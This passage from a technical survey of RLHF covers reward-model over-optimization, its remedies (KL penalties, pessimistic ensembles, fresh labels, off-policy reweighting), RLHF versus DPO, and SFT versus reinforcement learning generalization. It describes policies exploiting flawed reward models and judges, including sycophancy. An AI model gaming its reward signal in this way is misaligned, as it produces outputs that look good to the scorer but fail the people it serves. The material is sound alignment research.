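The team then drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ line still explained 95% to 96% of the variation, although $\log M$ fit slightly better for the smallest model. Aouad and colleagues suggest that when labels are noisy, larger datasets are needed to see the pattern clearly.

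The formula suggests letting the budget $K$ grow in step with $\log M$. A smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimization. Ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing the budget by about 2.3 nats. But the construction that comes close to the ceiling has $\sqrt{M}$ in place of $M$, which would justify an increase of only 1.2 nats. Developers also don't know $p$, so they would still have to use trusted judgments to find the best budget once, and could then adjust it as their data grow.

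The ideal reward model in this theory gives an average score to any answer its data provides no information about, so exceeding the data limit neither improves nor reduces quality. Quality can fall with real reward models because they extrapolate to such answers. The experiments measured the height of the peak but did not test a rule for $K$, use human labels, or train a policy with reinforcement learning.

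### KL penalties and early stopping

The simplest remedy is to optimize less, either by stopping training early or by putting more weight on the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found the two equivalent in their experiments, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a larger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

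Neither remedy corrects the reward model, and both need a trusted measure of quality to find the stopping point. A KL distance that works for one method doesn't carry over to another, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement. KL measures how much the probabilities changed, not how much harm the change does, so a capable optimizer might find a harmful change that adds little KL.

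A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimization can also prevent much of the improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against a single reward model that had been trained with 25% of its labels flipped. A penalty weight of 0.2 stopped quality from falling, but the final policy was considerably worse than the best one they obtained with other methods.

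### Ensembles and pessimism

Those other methods used five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The models tend to agree on familiar outputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement is a warning that a score may be wrong. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_5$:

$$\text{Average: } \bar r \qquad \text{Worst case: } \min_i r_i \qquad \text{Uncertainty-weighted: } \bar r - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_i)$$

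Suppose the five models give output C scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, and give output A scores from 0.52 to 0.56. C still has the higher average, at 0.64, but its lowest score is 0.3, while A's is 0.52. Ranking outputs by their lowest score is a form of pessimism, like the penalty on rarely recorded actions in offline reinforcement learning.

With best-of-n sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$, neither pessimistic method over-optimized. Their final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. Averaging did over-optimize on the noisy labels. With reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty eliminated the rest without a visible loss of performance, at a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of the weight needed with a single reward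 model.

Pessimism can't help if all the models make the same mistake. If all five scored C at about 0.64, the lowest score would still favor C. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of over-optimization that ensembles didn't fix because their members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately, presumably because their errors were less alike. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that is best for the models' average reward, including any bias they share. If the comparisons favor apologies, every reward model trained on them will probably favor apologies too.

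### New labels on the policy's new outputs

Collecting new human judgments on the current policy's outputs addresses the distribution shift directly, as DAgger does in imitation learning. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is $b\,d\log k$ higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,bd$, while going from three to four adds $0.29\,bd$. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round.

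In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a larger reward model labeled answers to 1,000 prompts in place of people. After one round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. Policies from the fourth round kept a positive gold reward at similar distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

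The most reliable method was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from the SFT model every round. When the team instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had already over-optimized often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. The drawback of restarting is that the policy has to relearn the previous round's improvements each time.

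A cheaper option is to reweight the old comparisons so that those most like the current policy's outputs count for more. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this each time it retrains the reward model. In its tests, the method reached a higher gold reward than any setting of the KL penalty. But reweighting makes the estimates noisier and can't provide information about outputs unlike any in the comparisons.

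When people do label new outputs, it matters which ones they see. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge that is right about typical outputs but overrates a few rare ones. In the paper's simplified model, a label corrects the score of only the output it describes. If 100 different bad outputs together make up 0.1% of what the original policy writes, even 70,000 labels on that policy's outputs can leave enough errors for strong optimization to exploit. About 1,500 labels are enough, with 95% confidence, if the labeled outputs are drawn from a distribution that the paper calls the envelope.

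To build the envelope, developers optimize a trial policy against the current judge, then sample its outputs with extra weight on the rarer ones. The method also worked in experiments on clinical note writing and sycophancy, while labeling the original policy's outputs did not fix the problem. The theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth. Like every remedy that relies on new labels, the method also needs labelers who can recognize bad outputs, and people often can't when an answer is wrong but convincing.

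### Training without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to over-optimization, even though it fits the policy directly to human choices. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, each with seven penalty weights. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against the posters' own.

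As the policies moved further from the SFT model, their win rates rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the curve well. With weak penalties, most policies peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimized most, while the largest showed little or no over-optimization with IPO, a variant whose loss aims for a fixed margin between the two answers. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem, so the models weren't only exploiting a preference for longer summaries.

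This happens because the comparisons don't determine the policy. DPO's loss depends on how the probabilities of the two compared answers change relative to each other, not on the probability of an answer that nobody compared. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that writes A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that almost always writes C and splits the remaining probability equally between A and B. In the experiments, how well a policy's implied rewards predicted human choices was a poor predictor of how well it wrote.

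*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies pessimism to DPO too, by training several policies and using the lowest of the rewards they imply. But DPO leaves developers without a separate reward model to inspect. Ordinary DPO also never samples from the policy during training, so developers have no built-in opportunity to notice that the outputs have become strange.

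### Why imitation does not fail in this way

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against thinking of RLHF as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss. Behavior cloning has no learned reward for the policy to exploit. Its loss is lowest when the policy matches the demonstrators, so better optimization brings the policy closer to what people did. Training for too long can still overfit the demonstrations, but it doesn't steer the policy toward outputs that a flawed reward model scores too highly.

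In the three-output example, a perfect clone of the original policy still writes C 2% of the time. Its average quality stays at 0.74, without reaching the 0.82 that mild optimization achieves or falling to 0.47.

This protection disappears once a learned score guides training, as in inverse reinforcement learning. It also disappears if developers sample many answers, keep those that a reward model scores highest (best-of-n sampling) and fine-tune on them. The fine-tuning step is imitation, but the policy copies the answers that the reward model selected, including any that it scored too highly.

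## What a reward model adds to the same human data

Over-optimization limits how far a learned reward can improve a policy, but moderate optimization worked well in three early OpenAI studies. In each, people preferred models trained with a reward model to models trained only by imitation. Each study also used extra human data to train the reward model, so the results don't show what a reward model would have added to the same data.

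### Early comparisons with human raters

Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from both kinds of model with those written by Reddit posters. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web with text commands, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. Ouyang and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT on requests from OpenAI's customers.

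| Study | Demonstrations | Added judgments | How often people preferred the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 117,000 posters' summaries | 64,832 comparisons | Against the posters' summaries: 43% for SFT, 61% for a smaller RLHF model |
| Nakano and colleagues | 6,000 answers found by browsing | 21,500 comparisons | Against the cloned model: 58% for reinforcement learning, 68% for best-of-64 |
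| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to 13,000 prompts | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Against the SFT model: 73% for RLHF |

In the summarization study, raters gave the top score for overall quality to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, compared with 20% for an SFT model of the same size and 23% for summaries by the original Reddit posters. But the posters were writing for other Reddit users, while the raters followed detailed instructions about what makes a good summary. Only the RLHF model had a chance to learn those standards. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required as much labeling time for high-quality demonstrations as for comparisons. The comparisons had already taken thousands of hours, and they considered matching that too expensive.

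*WebGPT* largely avoids this problem because its demonstrators and raters worked to similar instructions. In 56% of comparisons, people preferred the best-of-64 model's answers to the demonstrators' answers, but that model used far more computation per answer than the cloned model. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 sampling helped little.

Tuning only the cloned model's number of training passes and sampling temperature closed much of the gap the team had first seen between cloning and reinforcement learning. Without this tuning, the comparison would have made the reward model look much more useful than it was.

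The study also allows a rough estimate of what more demonstrations would have achieved. Doubling their number raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13 points, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons against the model trained on half as many. If that trend continued, matching the 58% for reinforcement learning would take about 28,000 more demonstrations, roughly the number of comparisons the team collected. Matching best-of-64 would take more than 300,000. The trend comes from datasets of 6,000 demonstrations or fewer, so these figures could be far off.

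People who had supplied no training data preferred Ouyang and colleagues' RLHF model about as often as its own labelers did, so its lead didn't come only from fitting those labelers' tastes. But the SFT baseline had also benefited from the labelers' rankings, because the team used the reward model trained on them to choose which version of the baseline to keep. Although the baseline began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, as measured by the imitation loss, further passes improved both its reward-model score and people's ratings.

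More demonstrations would not have helped if they covered tasks unlike the ones customers wanted. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks. Labelers preferred these models to the SFT model only 30% and 27% of the time, although the SFT model had learned from just 13,000 prompts. The public collections mostly contained tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

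### A puzzle about information

A developer with a fixed set of comparisons can fit a reward model and then train a policy on it, or fit the policy to the comparisons directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues ask why using a reward model should ever produce a better policy.

A result in information theory, the data processing inequality, suggests that it shouldn't. Let $W$ be what people want, $D$ the comparisons, $\hat r$ the reward model and $\hat\pi$ the policy trained on it. If each is computed only from the one before, then

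$$I(W; \hat\pi) \;\le\; I(W; \hat r) \;\le\; I(W; D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Fitting a reward model can lose some of the information in the comparisons but can't add any. The policy's new outputs don't add any either, because the reward model labels them and no person does.

A common argument for letting a learner act is that it can practice recovering from its mistakes. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to ordinary language models, which can't delete a token they have written. Even so, training a reward model and then optimizing the language model against it has beaten fitting the language model directly to the human data in comparisons by universities, companies and open-source developers.

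### Deriving DPO

The direct method in most of these comparisons is DPO. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

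Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. Fortunately, it is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward-model loss into a loss for the policy:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

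Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implied reward gap is $0.1 \times \log 4$, or 0.14 points, so the policy predicts that raters choose the first answer 53% of the time. Training keeps widening the gap if they choose it more often than that.

Each DPO update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, by an amount that depends on how wrong the implied rewards are. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly by two points gets a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.12 for a pair it ranks correctly by two points. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without these weights. DPO, which includes them, matched or beat RLHF on summarization and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. Two-stage training therefore often has an advantage, but not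 always.

### Why the two methods should tie

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same best solutions if the reward model and the policy are equally expressive. Any policy can serve as a reward model, by scoring a finished answer with the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)$$

In the simplest version of the theorem, these are the only reward models available, there is no reference policy, and reinforcement learning maximizes the reward plus a bonus for varied output. The reward model that best fits the comparisons is then $r_{\hat\pi}$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct fitting would choose. The best policy for a reward $r$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^r$. The best policy for $r_{\hat\pi}$ is therefore $\hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning ends with the same policy as direct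 fitting.

RLHF and DPO agree in another version that includes the reference policy. Suppose raters choose summary A over summary B in three of four comparisons, the reference policy writes both equally often, and $\beta = 1$. The reward model gives A a lead of $\log 3$, or 1.10 points, and the ideal RLHF policy writes A 75% of the time. DPO fits a policy whose log-ratio gap is 1.10, which is the same policy.

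The theorem holds no matter how few comparisons there are, but it assumes perfect optimization. The version with a reference policy also assumes that the model can represent the best policy. If several solutions fit the comparisons equally well, both methods have the same set of possible solutions, but in real training they may reach different ones.

### The same data, starting point and optimizer

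To find out where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues trained models from the Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts, using human comparisons from the earlier summarization study. They used DPO to optimize the policy in both methods, so the optimizer couldn't explain any difference:

1. For the offline method, they trained the SFT model on the human comparisons with DPO.
2. For the online method, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons. It started from the same SFT model and had one extra layer to output a score.
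3. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them.
4. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries of each post became a new pair, and the policy trained on these pairs with DPO.

Online training consistently outperformed offline training. In a test with different amounts of data, its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. It also did better when both methods took the same number of training steps. A round of online training improved a policy already trained offline on the same comparisons.

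GPT-4o judged the summaries, so online training might have been exploiting GPT-4o's preferences. To check, the team measured the policies' performance on the objective that both methods are meant to optimize, and the extra online round improved that too. The experiment carefully tests learning a separate reward model and using it on new outputs, although the usual RLHF algorithms might behave somewhat differently from online DPO.

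### Explanations that account for only part of the gap

Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations for the gap and find evidence against five of them, at least as complete accounts.

A policy's own outputs might be more useful to train on than old ones, but it is unclear what they add, because the reward model that labels them was trained on the old ones. In principle, a developer could compute the ideal policy from the reward model without sampling any outputs. Nobody can carry out that computation over every possible summary, so sampling new outputs may still help in practice.

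DPO may also be worse at keeping the policy close to the reference policy. Its loss doesn't directly control the probability of outputs that nobody compared, and earlier theoretical work proved that it needs comparisons covering a wider range of outputs than online methods do. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap between DPO and online methods, but point out that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap in earlier studies, and that online methods also do better on tasks where staying close to the reference policy helps little.

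Extra samples might make the best policy easier to find even if they contain no new information, just as filling in more squares of a sudoku makes it easier to solve when the original squares already determine the answer. To test this, the team added posts from the SFT dataset to the online training. This nearly tripled the number of training pairs but barely changed the win rate.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data, and the human comparisons included outputs from many different models. To test this, the team built a narrower dataset, using only summaries from the SFT model and labels from GPT-4o. Online training that started from the SFT model now did only about as well as offline DPO. But a round of online training still improved the offline DPO policy, so varied data can't explain the whole advantage of online training.

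The fifth explanation is that reward models judge unfamiliar outputs better than policies do. The experiments partly support this, since best-of-n sampling produced better summaries with separate reward models than with the rewards implied by DPO policies. But the separate reward models were also more accurate on familiar held-out comparisons, and accuracy on familiar comparisons rose and fell with accuracy on unfamiliar outputs. A complete explanation would also have to account for their advantage on familiar comparisons.

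### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one, a difference they call a generation-verification gap. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find the route, a policy has to choose the correct turn at every junction. A learner could pick up the rule for judging from a few example routes, but would need examples from all over the maze to learn the turns directly.

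A similar difference exists in text. A reward model scores a finished summary once. A policy has to choose each token with all the possible endings in mind. The relevant quantity is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{\xi \text{ that continues } (s,a)} e^{r(\xi)}$$

where the sum runs over every complete summary that begins with the text so far, $s$, followed by the token $a$. (This version leaves out the reference policy and sets $\beta = 1$.) Suppose one opening word leads to four possible endings with rewards of 2, 0, 0 and 0, and another leads to four endings with a reward of 1 each. The sums are 10.4 and 10.9, so the ideal policy slightly prefers the second word, although the best ending follows the first. DPO has to learn these totals from the comparisons. In the two-stage method, the reward model learns only the scores of finished summaries, and reinforcement learning works out the rest by practice.

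This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality. The comparisons contain the same information in both cases, but the two-stage method searches through fewer possible explanations for them. It first finds a simple reward that fits, then searches only for a policy that is good according to that reward. Direct fitting searches through every policy that could explain the comparisons, including many that no simple reward would favor. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct fitting would do equally well if it were restricted to the same policies, but the only convenient way they know to restrict it is to learn a reward first.

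Some reward models are as large as the policy and could represent equally complicated rules. To account for them, the explanation relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules when those fit the data. Researchers have observed this tendency in many settings but disagree about its cause.

A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which is one sign that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A much larger reward model did no better.

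### Two cases with no advantage

If this explanation is right, a reward model should stop helping when judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In one test, the model wrote summaries of only two words so that the task required almost no planning. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons. Online training raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

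In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with the poster's own summary. To score a summary by this measure, a reward model has to predict what the poster wrote, and a model that can predict this can also write it. Online training didn't improve the score, but an extra pass of offline DPO improved it slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

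These results fit the explanation, but they also fit some competing ones. When summaries are only two words long, a set of comparisons covers far more of the possible outputs, so DPO should also have less trouble with outputs that nobody compared. With ROUGE-L, a reward model can't reliably score summaries of a new post because the score depends on the poster's own summary, which isn't part of the model's input. Its labels would therefore be poor regardless of why reward models usually help.

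If the explanation is right, the gap should also disappear with enough comparisons, because they would eventually determine the right policy directly. In the experiments, the gap stayed roughly constant as the data grew. Swamy and colleagues take this to mean that even the full dataset is much too small to close it. They may be right, but then the prediction remains untested.

Some studies cited for this explanation found that reinforcement learning did better than imitation on reasoning tasks. Many of the rewards in these studies came from automatic checks of the answer, which add new information about correctness. A reward model fitted to a fixed set of human comparisons can't add such information, so these studies are weaker evidence for this explanation.

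### Judging without being able to produce

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that the rewards implied by DPO policies are usually less accurate than those from separate reward models. But they deny that this is because a DPO policy has to learn to produce good answers in order to recognize them.

Their test used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very hard to find. They trained a model with a billion parameters to prefer correct routes to incorrect ones. Its implied rewards were higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. When the team asked the same model to write routes, it produced no correct ones.

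This is possible because DPO's implied reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how large it is. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of correct answers needs to grow by a factor of at most about 22,000 for their reward to exceed that of incorrect answers by one point. If the original model would write a correct route once in a trillion attempts, the trained model may still write one only once in 45 million.

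Razin and colleagues instead blame DPO's sensitivity to the exact wording of answers. DPO training raises the probability of the tokens in a chosen answer, lowering the probability of other tokens that could have appeared in the same place. Those may include synonyms, so an answer with the same meaning can lose reward. A separate reward model scores an answer using the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

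In a simple demonstration, models were trained to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Separate reward models and implied rewards were both perfectly accurate on the original replies. On reworded versions, the separate reward models were still perfect, but the implied rewards picked the right reply only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Larger tests on six models showed the same weakness when answers were paraphrased or translated. But when the subject changed, for example from general chat to math or code, the implied rewards did as well as separate reward models or better.

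This may explain why separate reward models were more accurate in the summarization experiments, where a policy constantly produces new wordings of similar content. But judging an output is still different from producing one. The network that recognized correct routes couldn't write any, which shows that fitting comparisons well doesn't guarantee a useful policy. Reinforcement learning wouldn't have helped either, since the network never wrote a correct route to reward.

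### When each method should win

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that both models are expressive enough. With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, the better method depends on which model is too limited:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model can represent the ideal policy | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
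| Policy model can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When the reward model is expressive enough but the policy model is not, RLHF still learns the right reward and then finds the best policy the model can represent. DPO can learn a worse policy, because the policy that best predicts raters' choices isn't always the one that earns the most reward. In the worst case, generating new pairs from the current policy doesn't fix this, even when the labels reflect people's true preferences.

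If the reward model is too limited but the policy is not, the extra step of fitting a reward model loses something important, and fitting the policy directly to the human data avoids the loss. This could matter in practice, since Ouyang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter policy against a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They had found that training a reward model as large as the policy could be unstable.

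When both models are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO again perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform them. Because the online labels in this analysis follow people's true preferences, the result supports collecting new human comparisons more than reusing old ones through a reward model.

Shi and colleagues also prove that a reward model can need less data, which supports the idea behind the generation-verification gap. In their example, answers have $d$ features, but only $k$ of them affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the errors are of the following order, leaving out constants and minor factors:

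$$\text{DPO: at least } \frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{Reward model: at most } \frac{k \log d}{n}$$

With 10,000 features, 10 of which matter, and 100,000 comparisons, these come to 0.1 and 0.0009. A reward model can be trained by searching for a rule that uses only a few features. DPO can't exploit that simplicity, because the rule becomes complicated when expressed as a policy. The gain requires a training method that favors simple rules, and the best rate comes from limiting the number of features directly. A more practical method, which penalizes large weights, has a guarantee of about 0.03 in the same example. The proof shows that such a gap can exist, but it is still uncertain how much of the gap in real language models has this cause.

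### Learning a reward from demonstrations

The same question arises with human demonstrations, which a developer can copy directly or use to infer a reward through inverse reinforcement learning. The usual argument for inferring a reward is that it is often simpler than the behavior it explains. This is an older form of the argument that judging behavior is easier than producing it.

Generating new outputs isn't enough by itself. SPIN (2024) treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison with the model's own answer to the same prompt. Swamy and colleagues prove that with a linear loss, SPIN's average update is identical to that of ordinary SFT. The demonstrations push the model in the same direction in both methods, and the model's own answers add nothing on average, because pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the model writes it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

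A different loss or a separately learned reward can break this equivalence, and Swamy and colleagues cite several studies in which interactive versions of SFT beat ordinary SFT. They expect the generation-verification gap to explain these results too, but their own experiments tested only comparisons.

SPIN's assumption that demonstrations are always better than the model's outputs can also be wrong. In the summarization study, people preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own more than half the time. Training that model to favor the posters' summaries would have undone some of its improvement.

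### Fitting demonstrations and comparisons together

In standard RLHF, the demonstrations train the SFT model and the comparisons train the reward model. A developer can instead look for one reward that explains both:

$$\max_r \;\; \sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \log \pi_r(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the ideal policy for the reward $r$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the comparisons. Because $\pi_r$ changes whenever the reward does, the developer has to train the reward and the policy together.

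Demonstrations and comparisons can each provide information that the other lacks. Suppose there are three possible summaries, and raters have compared only B and C, choosing B three times out of four. The comparisons put B 1.10 points above C but don't determine where A belongs. Suppose ten people also write summaries, and six write A, three write B and one writes C. If the reference policy writes all three equally often and $\beta = 1$, these demonstrations put A 0.69 points above B. They also put B 1.10 points above C, which matches the comparisons, so one reward explains all the data.

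Combining demonstrations and preferences has worked in simpler settings. Ibarz and colleagues trained game-playing agents on both in 2018, and this typically worked substantially better than using either alone, according to *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024). Later robotics methods also learned from both, but they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features the designers had chosen, and they needed people to keep answering new questions. The 2024 paper proposes a joint method for aligning models that doesn't need hand-picked features.

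Any gain from using demonstrations and comparisons together, rather than either alone, comes partly from having more data, as it did in the early OpenAI studies. Standard RLHF is a fairer baseline for joint fitting because it also uses both sources, but one after the other. Joint fitting should help most when comparisons are scarce and the demonstrations are good. If the demonstrators share a bad habit, joint fitting makes the reward model learn it too, leaving it less able to correct the habit.

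## New tasks and forgotten skills

Training a model on one task can help it with tasks it has never seen, but can also damage skills it already had. Studies often report both effects as "generalization". Comparing each score with the score before training separates them. A rise on an unfamiliar task means something useful carried over, and a fall means the model lost something.

Most experiments on these questions base the reward on a check that a program can run, such as whether an arithmetic expression equals 24. They therefore compare imitation with reinforcement learning, but not with RLHF, where the reward is an imperfect estimate of what people want. Most of the demonstrations also come from other programs.

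### Card games and street directions

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed instructions through city streets. It had to answer with compass directions such as "northeast" in training, and with relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

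The team first trained the model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the percentage of card games the model won and of navigation steps it chose correctly under the changed rules.

| Test | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
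| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets shown in pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning gained 3 to 11 points. In all four tests, SFT lost more than reinforcement learning gained, so most of the gap between the two methods comes from SFT's losses. The starting model already chose the right relative direction at 81% of steps, and training on compass directions nearly eliminated that skill.

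Reinforcement learning helped more when only the appearance of the task changed. Training on routes in New York raised the model's score on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and lowered it to 11.1% with SFT.

Some of this advantage may not carry over to RLHF, where a reward model normally gives one score and no comment. The checking program returned a comment after each wrong answer, and the model could try again. Reinforcement learning improved the score under the changed card rule by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one round.

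Reinforcement learning also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without any SFT, the original model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker couldn't use, and every run failed. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under the changed rule.

### Robots in unfamiliar conditions

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison, known as RL4VLA, on a simulated robot arm. The policy was OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements. The robot had to pick up an object and put it in a container. For SFT, a motion-planning program generated the demonstrations, and success stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, the simulator gave a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it.

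In unfamiliar conditions, the policy trained with reinforcement learning succeeded about 75% of the time and the SFT policy about 55%, according to Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. They repeated the experiment and got a better SFT policy from only 2,000 demonstrations by stopping the training early. Their success rates, in percent, were:

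| Conditions | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 82 | 92 |
| New tables, textures and image noise | 74 | 76 |
| New objects, containers and wordings | 60 | 75 |
| New positions, or an object that moves midway | 46 | 82 |
| Average of the three unfamiliar kinds | 62 | 77 |

Reinforcement learning helped most where the robot had to adjust its movements. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the SFT policy carried on as planned after the object had moved, while the policy trained with reinforcement learning recovered from failed grasps. This looks like compounding error, since the planner's demonstrations probably included few recoveries. Reinforcement learning gave almost no advantage with new tables and textures, perhaps because practicing with the same scenery doesn't prepare a robot for new scenery.

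Practicing recoveries should still help if people, rather than a simulator, judge success, because anyone can see whether an object is in a bowl. The benefit is less certain with a learned reward. Tien and colleagues' reward models predicted comparisons very accurately, but the robots trained on them still often failed.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always help robots with new situations. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a different robot model by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for success on the training instructions and scenes. Reinforcement learning changed the model's scores on the two hardest kinds of generalization test by no more than four points. Changing the imitation data helped more, and most of that gain remained after reinforcement learning.

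### Longer training and better demonstrations

SFT can also improve performance on unfamiliar tasks. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, on 20,480 math problems with solutions written by a larger model. The solutions included long reasoning with false starts and checks, and the team kept only those with correct answers.

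After one pass through the data, the model was much better at math but had gained little elsewhere and had got worse on some tests, which is the usual finding. But over eight passes, many of the scores that had fallen rose above their starting level. The model's answers became much longer during the dip and then shorter again. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers who train only briefly can mistake incomplete training for a limit of supervised fine-tuning.

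They also trained the same model on three other datasets of about the same size. The table gives scores in percent at the end of training.

| Training data | Competition math | Coding | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Math solutions with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
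| Human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| A number game with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

In the number game, the model combines given numbers into a target by trial and error. The game contains no science, yet training on it raised the science score by 9 points. The model probably carried over a way of working, such as trying something, checking it and going back.

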